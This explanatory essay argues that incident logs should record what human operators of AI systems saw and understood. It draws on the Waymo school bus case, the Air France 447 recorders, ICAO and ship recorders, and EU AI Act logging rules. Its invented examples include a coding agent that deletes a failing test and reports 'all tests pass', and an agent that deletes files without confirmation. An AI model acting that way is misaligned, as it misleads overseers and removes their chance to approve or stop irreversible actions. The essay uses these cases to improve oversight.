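# Logging what operators understood about an AI system, not only what the system did

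## Why a record of the machine's actions does not explain a human mistake

Many AI systems work alongside a person who approves their actions, corrects them, or answers questions the software cannot settle alone. When harm follows, investigators can usually consult a log of what the system did, but they often still have to guess what the person understood. Logging what operators understood means also recording what the person's screen showed, which warnings reached them, what they asked, and when and how they stepped in. This record is meant to help explain why someone misjudged an AI system. A traffic incident in Texas in January 2026 is a simple example of the problem, because the human contribution was a single word.

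### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car came upon a school bus picking up children on East Oltorf Street in Austin. The bus was heading west and had stopped in the right-hand lane with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers to stop for such a bus and stay stopped. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a page of preliminary facts from the US National Transportation Safety Board, gives the sequence of events. The Waymo car, which was empty and travelling east, was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. The Waymo car's software sent a prompt to remote assistance, the staff who advise the company's cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went past on the Waymo's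 right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it did the same. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and there was no crash.

The NTSB released these facts on 3 March 2026. In September its page still carried the preliminary text, with the probable cause undetermined. That is not unusually slow, since the self-driving safety specialist Phil Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected when the inquiry opened that the final report would take 12 to 24 months. The trade publication School Bus Fleet nevertheless ran a headline on 5 March saying that the board had determined human error. The headline is understandable, because the bus had active signals and a person answered that it did not. But "human error" only restates that the answer was wrong. It does not explain why the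 person gave that answer, so it does not show what anyone should change.

The reason probably depends on what the agent was looking at, but the published facts do not establish which camera views the agent had open, how old or how sharp the pictures were, or how long the agent looked before answering. According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), agents have live feeds from the car's exterior cameras, which they can rewind, and a 3D rendering of what the car perceives around it. It is not known whether the agent in Novi used any of these on 12 January. The rewind function matters because agents do not follow a car along its route; according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), they take requests as the cars send them. The agent therefore came to the scene after the bus had stopped, and would not have seen the arms swing out without rewinding.

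Delay is the explanation that has drawn the most political attention. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on seven self-driving companies from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, raises the question of whether a slow connection had given the agent outdated information. Waymo had told the senator, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), that the median one-way delay for its US centres is about 150 milliseconds. A delay of that size could hardly hide a stationary bus with its stop arms out. But a median doesn't show how long the worst delays are, and Waymo gave no figure for the worst case, although the senator had asked for one. A feed that froze for several seconds on 12 January would be consistent with the company's median, as would a picture so compressed that the red lights blurred into the bodywork.

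Waymo's own files may not settle the matter. In the same letter, Waymo wrote that it logs and regularly audits every interaction between an agent and a vehicle, but its answer on logging does not mention recording the agent's screen. Tesla, Nuro and Motional, whose letters the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey published alongside Waymo's, also describe logs of remote actions or interactions. Waymo trains its agents with playback of real recorded events, so it may well be able to replay what the car's cameras captured that morning. That would establish what the agent could have seen, but not which part of it reached the screen.

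Regulators have begun to ask for some of this. Nearly six weeks before the January incident, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, sent Waymo a request about school buses, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). It asked for all video of remote assistance involvement in the earlier incidents, the time at which each car had requested help, and documents on how Waymo designs and changes the interface that agents use. In a separate inquiry into a Waymo car that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, NHTSA also asked about the location of the remote assistance and any delay associated with it, according to the questions Waymo reproduced in its reply. These are sensible questions, but an agency that asks them after an incident can obtain only what the company kept.

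The right repair depends on what caused the mistake. Before the January incident, Waymo had recalled 3,067 vehicles over a fault in how the driving software handled school buses. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo said that cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus could set off again before the bus had switched off its lights or pulled in its stop arm. That fault and the Austin incident would look the same on a camera mounted on the bus. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 NHTSA opened a query, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the software update had worked, because most of the violations had come after Waymo said the update was complete. If an agent gives a wrong answer because their view cuts off the stop arm, neither updating the driving software nor retraining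 the agent will prevent the mistake.

From a log of the car's actions, an investigator can tell whether a car set off unprompted or after an agent had answered a question. The log may also show whether the answer made any difference, which is worth checking because Waymo maintains that its cars can reject an agent's advice. But it cannot explain why the agent gave that answer.

### Operators, logs and misreadings

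Here, an operator is a person who supervises, approves, assists or corrects an AI system while it works. The agent in Novi was an operator despite never touching a steering control. A programmer who approves the commands of a coding agent (a program that writes and runs software largely by itself) is also an operator. An action log is a timestamped record of what the system received, computed and did. For the Austin car, it would include the sensor data, the software's estimate of whether the bus was loading, the prompt, and the decision to move off. It would also include the word "No", because the system received it.

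The interface state is what the operator's screen, sound and controls presented at a given moment, along with what was hidden or scrolled out of view. Action logs do not normally record it. For example, a log may record that the system sent six camera feeds to the operator's workstation, but not that the operator had enlarged one feed and had another window covering the others.

A misreading is an operator's false belief about what the system is doing, has done or will do next. The facts published so far about the Austin case fit several explanations, and not all of them involve a misreading. The agent may have looked at a blurred picture and concluded that the bus's lights were off, which would be a false belief about the bus rather than the system. The agent may have thought that the car was asking about another vehicle, or assumed that it would keep waiting whatever the answer, and either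 would be a misreading of the car. Or the agent may have meant to press "Yes" and hit the wrong key, which would involve no false belief.

### From machine state to action

There are several steps between an AI system's action and its operator's response, and a mistake can happen at any of them. The examples below are invented, but they show ordinary kinds of mistakes.

- Machine state, meaning what the system is doing and what it has computed about its surroundings: an invoice-checking model reads the wrong column and approves a payment, and the operator sees exactly what the model computed.
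- Display: a coding agent deletes a failing test, and the summary that it generates for the operator reads "all tests pass".
- Noticing: a warning appears in a side panel while the operator is reading the main window.
- Interpretation: the operator sees the label "paused" and takes it to mean that nothing is running, although jobs that the agent started earlier continue.
- Prediction: the operator knows that the agent is clearing out old files and expects a request for confirmation before any permanent deletion, but the agent deletes them without one.
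- Action: the operator decides to refuse a request and clicks "approve", because an update has swapped the two buttons.

The display step needs more attention with AI systems than it did with older machines. A pressure gauge can stick, but a coding agent often writes the prose summary that its operator uses to supervise it. If that summary is false, even an operator who reads it carefully and reasons well from it will end up with a false belief. An investigator who has only the action log would see that the agent deleted a test and the operator then approved the work, and would probably conclude that the operator was careless. The investigator would need the text of the summary, as it appeared on the screen at that moment, to see that the operator had been misinformed.

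A milder version of the same difficulty may affect remote assistance for cars. One of the agent's tools is a rendering of what the car's software detects. If the software's detection of the lights on the bus was uncertain and the rendering left them out, an agent who relied on the rendering would have no independent way to check whether the lights were there. The camera feeds would be better evidence, provided the agent had them open. It is not known whether this happened in Austin.

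The middle of this chain matches an established idea in human factors research. *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995), by the engineer Mica Endsley, describes three levels of situation awareness, which is roughly a person's grasp of what is going on around them. The levels are perceiving the relevant elements of a situation (noticing, in the chain), comprehending what they mean together (interpretation), and projecting what those elements will do in the near future (prediction). Endsley treated decisions and their execution as separate from situation awareness, so an operator may understand everything and still press the wrong button. Machine state and display come before the three levels and supply the information from which the operator builds awareness.

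One criticism of the concept bears directly on logging. In *Situation Awareness: Proceed with Caution*, also from 1995, the psychologist John Flach warned of circular reasoning, in which someone explains an operator's wrong response as a loss of situation awareness, then cites the wrong response as evidence of that loss. An investigator who wrote that the Novi agent "lost situation awareness" would be reasoning in the same way. The three levels are still useful for sorting possible explanations, but they explain a mistake only when there is some evidence, other than the mistake itself, of the level at which the operator's awareness failed.

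### Choosing what to record

This suggests that a field, meaning a single item stored in a log, is worth including if its value would differ under two rival explanations of the same mistake.

The agent's answer in Austin fails this test because every explanation considered so far leads to the same answer, "No". The log still needs to include the answer for other reasons, but the answer can't show whether the picture was cropped or the agent was inattentive. A record of which views were open and how they were framed would help. If the stop arms were outside every open view, the agent could not have noticed them, but if they were in plain sight, the mistake arose at a later step.

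Most fields are less decisive than that. One example is the time between the question appearing and the agent answering. Waymo measures its agents partly on handling time, so it presumably has a similar figure already. An answer within one second would suggest a hasty glance, though an experienced agent may recognise a scene almost at once. An answer after twelve seconds is unlikely to be a reflex, but the agent could have been studying a poor picture carefully or been distracted by something in the room. A field helps to choose between two explanations only to the extent that its reading is more likely under one than under the other.

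The table applies the test to the later steps of the chain, starting with the display. It leaves out breaks in the machine state because the action log already covers them.

| Where the chain may have broken | Rival explanations of the same mistake | Record that would help decide |
|---|---|---|
| Display, content missing | The stop arm was outside the open views, or it was in view and the agent overlooked it | The views on the screen, with their framing and anything covering them |
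| Display, content late | The picture was frozen or old, or it was current | The capture time of each frame beside the time it appeared on the screen |
| Display, content false | The AI's summary misreported its work, or the summary was correct and the operator misunderstood it | The summary as shown, set against the action log |
| Noticing | The operator never looked at the warning, or read it and thought it routine | Signs of attention such as opening, scrolling or gaze, and any question about the warning |
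| Interpretation | The operator took "paused" to mean that all work had stopped, or knew that jobs were running and thought them harmless | What the operator asked at the time, or a reply to a short question about the system's status |
| Prediction | The operator expected a confirmation request before deletion, or expected the deletion and accepted it | Instructions given beforehand, and the operator's reaction when the files disappeared |
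| Action | The operator hit the wrong control, or chose that control deliberately | Pointer and key movements, the position of the buttons, and any attempt to undo |

The records in the table that settle questions about the display are mostly technical and could be complete, because a computer drew the screen and can in principle store what it drew. Records further down the table are less direct. For example, an attempt to undo an approval within two seconds is good evidence of a slip, but the lack of one proves little, since the operator may not have noticed the slip.

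The test also depends on someone having thought of the rival explanations beforehand. A design team that imagines only inattentive operators will record signs of attention but not the summary text, and its log will then tend to support the team's original explanation. A partial remedy is to go through the chain for each kind of decision operators make and write down at least two ways each step could fail. In the Austin case, this might have produced an explanation that is easy to miss. Four cars had driven past the bus by the time the agent answered, and if the agent saw some of them, it would have been natural, though wrong, to conclude that the bus was not loading. To check this, an investigator would need to know which of those cars had crossed the agent's screen, and when. Three of the cars drove between the bus and the Waymo car, so they may also have briefly blocked the bus from view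 on the agent's display.

No log records belief directly. A screen recording is evidence of what an operator could see, and gaze data are evidence of where the operator's eyes pointed. A typed question is somewhat better, since it reveals something the operator wanted to know. Even the operator's own account is only a statement about a belief, made from memory and often with something at stake. Waymo wrote in its letter to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that it instantly decertifies agents who make mistakes until they complete remedial training. That is a reason to treat such an account with some care, but hardly a reason to ignore it. Hindsight is also a problem, because an investigator who already knows that the lights were strobing will find them at once in a saved frame and may underestimate how easily a person with a few seconds and no warning could miss them.

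The investigators of Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, had to rely on such indirect evidence to establish what the pilots' displays had shown. Reconstruction is the work of establishing after an event, moment by moment, what the operator could see, probably believed and did. It consists largely of comparing such traces. Suppose there were a recording of the Novi agent's screen, and it showed the stop arms clearly, in a current picture, for eight seconds. That would rule out the cropped view and the frozen feed as explanations. Investigators would still need the key record and the agent's own words to decide whether the agent had overlooked the arms, had seen them but understood "active signals" to mean something else, or had pressed the wrong key.

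## What aviation investigators lacked, and what they began to record

Aviation accident investigators have faced the same difficulty, though they have had far more data. A large airliner carries two recorders that can survive a crash. The flight data recorder stores measured values and system states, such as altitude, pitch, engine power, control surface positions and autopilot status. *Flight Recorders* (2018), from the Civil Aviation Authority of Singapore, requires it to store pitch at least four times a second, but the pilots' barometric setting only about once a minute. It keeps at least the last 25 hours of operation. The cockpit voice recorder keeps at least the last two hours, on most aircraft, of radio traffic, speech on the flight deck and other sounds picked up by the microphones.

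The flight data recorder is close to an action log. The voice recorder adds the audible part of the interface state, including the alarms, and often some evidence of how the pilots interpreted them. Neither records images of the screens, where the crew of a modern airliner gets most of its information.

### Air France 447

Air France 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic in the early hours of 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, published its *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* in 2012. According to the report, ice crystals had probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that sense airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected at 2:10:05. The captain was resting, and two copilots were in the cockpit. The one flying, in the right-hand seat, pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed,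 lost speed and stalled, its wings meeting the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. It stayed in the stall until it hit the sea, less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

Search teams raised both recorders in May 2011 from a depth of about 3,900 metres. The voice recorder's circuit boards had some damage, but the investigators recovered its full contents. The flight data recorder held around 1,300 parameters, and the investigators matched alarms to align the two recordings to within about a tenth of a second. The remaining gaps were due to the design of the recorders rather than the crash.

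The most awkward gap concerned airspeed. The cockpit showed it on a screen in front of each pilot and on a small standby instrument. The flight data recorder stored the speeds from the left-hand screen and the standby instrument. It stored the speed from the right-hand screen, which the flying pilot was using, only when the left-hand speed became invalid, and it did not mark the change of source.

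BEA reconstructed part of the missing speed data from the memory of the flight guidance computers, maintenance messages the aircraft had transmitted, and the flight data. The right-hand probe started to freeze between 2:10:03.5 and 2:10:05, thawed at least once, and was clear for good by 2:10:46 at the latest. The investigators drew up two versions of that interval, one with the longest possible freezing and one with the shortest, and had no grounds for preferring either. They concluded that the left-hand screen showed a wrong speed for 29 seconds and the right-hand screen for at most 61 seconds.

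Even a full record of the right-hand probe would not have established what the right-hand screen displayed. Shortly before the stall, the other copilot used a selector to switch the flying pilot's screen to a different source of air data, probably to give him a valid speed. The original source was about to recover, but the new one was still wrong, so the switch prolonged the false reading. An investigator with the sensor data but not the selector's position would have concluded that the flying pilot got his airspeed back sooner than he did.

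What the flight director showed was harder to reconstruct. It is a pair of crossbars on each pilot's main screen that show how far to pitch and roll the aircraft to follow the selected path. The crossbars vanished and returned several times after the autopilot disconnected. The recorder held information about whether they were displayed, but not their positions, and even the on-off information had to be interpreted carefully. At 2:10:05 it registered the loss of the second flight director, which normally feeds the right-hand screen, but the crossbars stayed on that screen because the system substituted the first flight director's commands.

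BEA recalculated the crossbars' positions from the recorded modes and the partly known airspeeds to establish what inputs they had indicated to the pilot. The result was fairly precise for some periods, but for others, including ten seconds from 2:10:26, the investigators could establish only the highest position that the horizontal bar might have had. They found that the crossbars reappeared four seconds before the main stall warning, in a mode with a target climb rate of 1,400 feet per minute. The horizontal bar indicated slightly more nose-up, although recovery from a stall requires lowering the nose.

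The pilot's aircraft symbol stayed close to the flight director bar, on average slightly above it, and the investigators thought it likely that the flight director had influenced him. But they also noted that the crossbars could have led him to a pitch of about 12.5 degrees, a figure that pilots memorise for a stall warning just after take-off. He may have been holding that pitch from memory, and it happened to match the screen. In a later passage on cockpit design, BEA was more cautious and wrote that it was not certain the crew had followed the commands, or even noticed the crossbars appearing and disappearing. A picture of the screen would have shown where the bar was, but not whether the pilot was following it or holding a remembered pitch.

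The investigators were also unsure what the central warning screen had shown. It lists faults seven lines at a time, and when there are more messages than lines, the crew has to deal with the first ones and clear them before the rest appear. The investigators could not tell whether either copilot had cleared any messages. In reconstructing the screen, they assumed that nobody had, partly because neither copilot had mentioned doing so.

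Investigators could sometimes check their calculations against recorded speech. BEA also simulated the highest recommended cruising level that the flight computer would have displayed before the emergency, and found a brief peak of 37,500 feet at about 1:50. Two minutes later, the voice recorder captured the flying pilot telling the captain that the value had moved to "three seventy-five". The remark shows that the calculation was right and that the pilot had read the display. The investigators had no comparable check for the crossbars.

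The recorders had, in contrast, captured the stall warning well. A synthetic voice repeated "stall" over an alarm for 54 seconds without a break, and neither pilot referred to it. In a press release reproduced on BEA's *Accident to the Airbus A330 registered F-GZCP operated by Air France*, the bureau announced a working group of specialists in cognitive science, ergonomics and psychology and made the pilots' silence a priority for them. The final report offers several explanations. The copilots may not have registered the warning, because another alarm had been sounding for most of the time since the autopilot disconnected. They may have heard it and thought it false. Or the flying pilot may have believed that the aircraft was going too fast. The recordings give some support to this last explanation. He reduced thrust shortly before the warning, and the investigators calculated that his screen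 showed an arrow indicating acceleration at around the time it started. Fifty-one seconds into the warning, he said, "I have the impression we have speed". But he had applied full thrust in the meantime, which fits a stall better than an overspeed.

The investigators learned more by examining thirteen earlier cases in which Airbus A330s or A340s had lost reliable airspeed in cruise, and by interviewing some of the pilots. The stall warning had sounded in nine of the cases, and almost all the crews who heard it had found it surprising and irrelevant. Disbelief in the warning is therefore a credible explanation for the Air France crew's actions, although other crews' reactions are not direct evidence of what these two pilots thought.

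BEA asked the European and American regulators to require aircraft to record the crossbars' position and the flight values on the right-hand screen. It also asked the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets standards for international flight, to require an image recorder covering the whole instrument panel, with strict confidentiality rules for its use. One of its reasons was that the existing recorders could not show whether the crew had tried to re-engage the autopilot, because a failed attempt leaves the autopilot off. The bureau complained that investigators had made many such recommendations over the previous ten years without real progress.

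### The interface recording rule

In 2018, ICAO's governing council adopted a requirement for flight crew-machine interface recordings, which capture what the cockpit displays showed and which switches the crew operated. The foreword to ICAO's *Manual on Flight Crew-Machine Interface Recordings* (Doc 10101, 2021) refers to many investigations in which the two traditional recorders had not been enough to explain all the contributing factors, but it does not credit a particular accident. It gives the example of a pilot who points at a faulty gauge without speaking. ICAO did not require cockpit cameras because of privacy concerns, so the rule can be met by copying the screen contents electronically and sensing the switches. That would have answered most of the French investigators' questions about the displays, but it would not record a pilot pointing at a gauge.

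Singapore wrote the requirement into its own specifications in December 2018. CAAS lists the displays that a recording must include:

- the primary flight and navigation displays
- displays for monitoring aircraft systems
- engine indications
- traffic, terrain and weather displays
- crew alerting displays
- standby instruments
- the electronic flight bag, usually a tablet with charts and manuals, as far as is practical

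The controls are any switches or selectors that affect the aircraft's operation or navigation, or that select normal or alternate systems. The selector that prolonged the false airspeed reading on Air France 447 would fit both descriptions.

ICAO took its minimum recording rates for switches from the existing rules for flight data recorders. The landing gear selector and the de-icing selection need a reading every four seconds, and the autopilot's mode and status need one every second. A screen-capture system that records switches has to match these rates.

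ICAO also said that recording a screen does not remove the duty to record the data behind it. In its example, a video of the engine temperature display is no substitute for the temperature data, because the display may freeze. The video would then show a steady, normal reading while the engine overheated. The data alone would show the temperature rising, but not that the crew never saw it rise. An investigator needs both records, with times that can be matched, to discover that the screen had frozen.

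What the recorder captures also depends on where the signal is copied. One method in the manual places a splitter between the computer that generates the graphics and the unit that displays them, sending one signal to the pilot and the other to the recorder. This works only when the computer and the display are separate boxes, and ICAO notes that manufacturers increasingly combine them. Some display units also draw part of the picture themselves, for instance around an external video feed, and a copy taken before that stage would lack those additions. The copy would also show a normal picture if the display had gone dark.

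CAAS now requires the flight director's command to be recorded as a separate flight data parameter, once a second and with a resolution of half a degree, on aircraft whose makers apply for design approval on or after 1 January 2023. Such a record would have replaced most of the French calculation. But at 2:10:42 the crossbars returned for only about a second, so one reading a second would have captured them once or twice at best.

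The other requirement concerns data link, the text messages that air traffic controllers and crews exchange. Where controllers use these messages to direct a flight, the aircraft must record them. As far as practicable, the record must include when each message was displayed to the crew and when the crew responded. CAAS explains that investigators need the display time to put events on board in the right order. The sending time is not enough, because a message can wait in a queue or behind another page. With both the display and response times, an investigator can also work out how long the crew took to respond.

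The international rule requires full interface recording on aeroplanes with a maximum take-off mass above 27,000 kilograms, which includes nearly all airliners, but only if the application to approve the aircraft's design dates from 1 January 2023 or later. An Airbus A320 that leaves the factory in 2026 is exempt because its design is decades old. New airliner designs commonly take five years or more to gain approval, so probably no airliner in passenger service yet carries the recording because of this rule. The evidence that it helps comes from elsewhere. ICAO reports that investigators found interface recordings very useful where they had them, and that image recording has matured in lightweight recorders, but it also acknowledges that experience with image recorders is limited.

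### What a button press leaves behind

The manual splits a button press into three events. The first is a finger pressing a physical button or a touchscreen. The second is a signal that the button's control system holds for a minimum time so that the recorder does not miss a quick press. The third is the activation of whatever the button controls. ICAO works through two examples, with a minimum hold of 500 milliseconds and a recorder that takes four readings a second.

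| | Short press | Long press |
|---|---|---|
| The crew member presses for | 200 milliseconds | 750 milliseconds |
| The signal lasts for | 500 milliseconds | 750 milliseconds |
| The system | switches on one second after the press | was already on |
| The recording shows | a 500-millisecond press, then activation a second after it | a 750-millisecond press on a system already active |

The signal is held for 500 milliseconds so that a short press cannot fall between two readings. At four readings a second, the readings are 250 milliseconds apart, so without the hold a 200-millisecond press would be missed about one time in five. At the minimum rate of one reading a second, even the held signal would be missed about half the time, and a designer would need to hold it for at least a second. The hold also makes every press shorter than 500 milliseconds look the same in the recording, so investigators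 cannot distinguish a light, accidental touch from a firm press of nearly half a second.

An investigator can also learn from what a crew member does during the one-second delay between pressing the button and activation. A second press might mean that they thought the first had failed, and on a button that toggles, it could undo what they wanted.

A record of the long press gives some evidence of what the operator believed. The system was on before the press and may have stayed on, in which case its own log would show no change, but the record of the press would show that someone acted on it. Perhaps they thought it was off, wanted to turn it off, or were just making sure. The record alone isn't enough to tell which, but without it nobody would know there was anything to explain. Such a record would also have answered the French investigators' question about attempts to re-engage the autopilot.

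The recorder may similarly miss a toggle switch that a crew member flicks and returns within 200 milliseconds, because the movement can fall between two readings. ICAO also wants the recorder to recognise a switch resting between two positions, where that is possible, instead of assigning it to one of them.

### Ship recorders and a cockpit camera

Shipping began recording displays well before aviation did. Under rules of the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, passenger ships and larger cargo ships began to carry voyage data recorders in the early 2000s. These recorders store sound from the bridge, and the full version also stores images of the radar display as it appeared there, typically one every 15 seconds. Each image shows the range and settings the officer had chosen, which can determine whether a small vessel was visible on the screen.

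Fifteen seconds between images is reasonable for a ship, which takes minutes to turn or stop. On Air France 447, 46 seconds passed between the autopilot disconnecting and the main stall warning. A ship's recorder would have saved three or four images in that time and could have missed several of the crossbars' appearances. The right interval depends on how fast the display changes and how fast the operator has to react.

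Cockpit video helped investigators explain the loss of SpaceShipTwo, an experimental rocket plane that broke up over California during a test flight on 31 October 2014. The crew could rotate the plane's tail assembly upwards to slow its descent, and locks held the assembly in place during the climb. The NTSB found that the copilot had unlocked it at about Mach 0.8, when the procedure called for Mach 1.4. Aerodynamic forces then pushed the tail up without any command from the crew. The copilot died, and the surviving pilot told investigators that he had not known about the early unlocking, but the video showed the copilot moving the unlocking handle.

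This established what the copilot did, but not why. To explain that, the board had to consider the time pressure, vibration and acceleration in the cockpit, and the fact that he was working from memory. Even though his action was clear, the board also concluded that the company that built and tested the plane should have protected it against a single mistake of this kind.

### From cockpits to AI systems

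Several of these practices carry over to AI systems with little change. An AI system's log can store the data separately from the display, and record when an alert appeared as well as when the system sent it. It can also record a click on "approve" separately from its effect. Where the copy is made matters even more here, because a web browser or phone often renders the final display. A server's copy of a message may look quite different from what appeared on the operator's small screen with half the text collapsed.

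The French method of recalculating a display works less well for language models. It worked for aircraft instruments because they are predictable. When BEA fed the recorded pilot inputs into a simulation of the flight control computers, the simulated positions of the elevators, the surfaces that pitch the aircraft, matched the recorded ones to the end of the flight. BEA could recalculate the flight director for the same reason, apart from the missing airspeed. A language model that writes a summary for its operator usually chooses its words partly at random, and the company may have replaced the model by the time anyone investigates. Running it again might produce a summary that omits the crucial sentence or adds a warning the operator never received. This is another reason to store the summary as it appeared on the screen, and a page of text takes up far less space than a video.

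Cockpits also have a fixed set of instruments and controls, so regulators can list them. An investigator who knows which page a cockpit screen was on can look up its layout in a manual. Operators of AI systems resize windows, change settings and work on different devices, and the company may alter the interface every week. Their most important control is often a sentence they type in their own words, so a list of switches would cover only a small part of what they did.

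The larger difference is in how much investigators can learn about the operators. The Air France copilots had trained on the same type of aircraft, under procedures that the investigators could read. BEA knew when each of them had last practised a loss of airspeed in the simulator, and that the exercise had produced none of the fault messages that filled the screen on the night of the accident. This helped it judge what they were likely to recognise. Some AI operators, such as Waymo's remote agents, also have formal training. But the people who approve a coding agent's commands may range from senior engineers to people who have never written a program, and they can understand the same prompt differently. Their employer's training records, if there are any, will not show how each person understood it.

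The French investigators had thirteen comparable flights, several with important values missing. A company whose AI system shows the same approval prompt to thousands of people has far more cases to learn from, and could find out how often people misunderstand the prompt if it records more than their clicks.

Pilots in a crew of two also have to tell each other what they see and what they are about to do. Even on Air France 447, where the copilots communicated poorly, their few remarks are the most direct evidence of what they believed. An operator who works alone has no reason to speak, so the nearest equivalent is what they type to the system. A question such as "is it still running?" may be the only sign that they had lost track of what it was doing.

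## What AI laws, standards and logging tools record about the operator today

Aviation regulators now list the displays and switches that a recorder must capture, but no comparable list exists for AI systems. The nearest equivalents are the logging duties in European law, two technical standards that support them, an international rule for cars that keep their own lane, and a growing number of tools that log AI agents. These are mostly meant to record the machine, so what they capture about the operator tends to be incidental.

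### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, sets its heaviest duties for high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants, identify people by their faces or control a medical device. It divides them between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The Act uses "operator" to mean these organisations, not the person at the screen.

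*Article 12*, in the European Commission's official online copy, requires a high-risk system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over its lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, to monitoring it after sale, or to the deployer's own monitoring. For most systems, the article doesn't specify any fields to log, so the provider works out which events serve those purposes.

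Remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a watch list, is the exception. Its logs must record at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. The verifiers' identity is the only record of a person that Article 12 explicitly requires. This requirement follows from Article 14, under which the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

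Suppose two employees at a stadium confirm a false match and the guards stop the wrong man. A log that met the minimum would hold the employees' names, the camera image and the name of the database. It would not have to hold their verdicts, how long each of them looked, or the photograph and similarity score that the software displayed beside the camera image. It also would not establish that they checked separately. If the second employee's screen already showed a green tick from the first, the second confirmation was worth much less, but an investigator could not tell this from the log.

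The European Commission's *Article 14* comes closer to covering what the operator understood. It requires providers to supply a high-risk system in a way that lets the people overseeing it understand its capacities and limits, notice anomalies, remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, interpret that output correctly, override it and stop the system. Interpreting output correctly roughly means not misreading it, which is what an investigator would want to check. But the article regulates how the system is designed. It calls for suitable interface tools but doesn't require anyone to record what those tools displayed or whether the overseer understood it on a particular day. A provider could presumably comply by running usability tests before the system went on sale.

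Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise (quoted in full in a guide to records by Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA, 2025). The European Commission's *Article 26* puts the same duty on deployers. It also requires them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to tell workers before using a high-risk system at the workplace.

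Both duties to keep logs cover only logs that the AI system itself generates. This could matter because deployers often display an AI system's output inside other software. For example, a hospital may show a model's risk score in its patient records program. If that program kept a history of what it displayed, the history would not obviously count as a log generated by the AI system, and the hospital could probably delete it without breaching Article 26.

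One could reasonably argue that the Act already requires more than it spells out. Article 12 covers events relevant to finding situations that may result in a risk, and a display that misleads its overseers is such a situation. A provider whose own risk analysis listed misreading the display would have some difficulty defending a log that could never reveal it. But the argument works only if the provider has thought of misreading, and the practical guidance published so far gives it little reason to.

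AESIA's guide, which is not legally binding, recommends going through the measures against each risk and deciding which events need evidence. Its list of common log contents includes the identity of the user or system that logged the event, the time of each action, the model version, inputs and outputs, and any alerts. Its example for human oversight is an AI system that delivers insulin. The suggested log contains the time, type and amount of each dose, blood glucose before and after, other medicines, changes to the prescription, and alerts. It has no entry for what the patient's device displayed, so the log of a low-glucose alert would look the same whether the patient's phone was on silent or the alarm sounded and the patient switched it off.

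For its example of a staff promotion system, AESIA suggests recording the assessors' comments and the justification for each decision. This is the closest any of this legal material comes to evidence of what operators believed. A manager who wrote "top score for leadership" about a score that measured attendance would leave clear evidence of having misread it. But most justifications would be about the candidate rather than the system, and managers write them knowing that someone may check.

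*Record-Keeping*, aai-institute's guide for engineers, connects Article 12 with four practices that all concern the model and its data: logging each inference, tracking experiments, versioning datasets, and giving every model-building run an identifier.

None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, set their start date as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and biometric identification. The date is 2 August 2028 for AI that is high-risk because of the product safety laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

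The amendment also lets the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI, order the companies it supervises directly to retain data and documents, but such an order cannot recover what a screen showed if nobody recorded it. The guidelines that the Commission has to write on applying Articles 8 to 15 are more promising, because the Commission could name display records there as one way of meeting Article 12.

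### The two logging standards

Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail that the Act leaves out. A provider that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to comply with the law, so most providers will have little legal reason to add anything the standard omits. Two standards cover logging. ISO/IEC 24970 is the international specification for AI system logging, and EN 18229-1 is a European standard that builds on it and connects it to the Act (Smith, 2026, *Two standards, one architecture*).

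Neither standard was final on 5 June 2026. Smith reported that day that the international text had reached its final draft and that the European text was at the enquiry stage, when national standards bodies comment and vote. Later evidence on the international text conflicts. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body DIN, lists it as ISO/IEC 24970:2026, which suggests that publication is settled, but StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* still listed it as a final draft in early December.

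*EU AI Act* (2025), by the German electrical engineering association VDE, summarizes the 2025 draft clause by clause. The draft has three triggers for logging: routine operation, automated monitoring such as performance or safety checks, and human oversight, meaning interventions by users or operators. Under the third trigger, an operator's approval, refusal, correction, takeover or stop is itself a reason to write a log entry. Article 12 contains no such explicit rule for any system.

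The information VDE lists for logging is mostly about errors. It covers error codes, messages, severity and system context, and how the system handled the error: the operation that failed, any retries, the fallback, notification of the user, escalation and recovery. The list also includes timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers.

VDE's summary contains no clause that requires a record of what the operator's screen displayed. The closest item is "user notification", which is one of the steps the software takes after an error. An entry there would show that the system had sent a notice, but not whether the notice appeared. These entries would also leave out ordinary output. If a coding agent deletes a failing test and then reports "all tests pass", the software has not registered an error, so it sends no notification.

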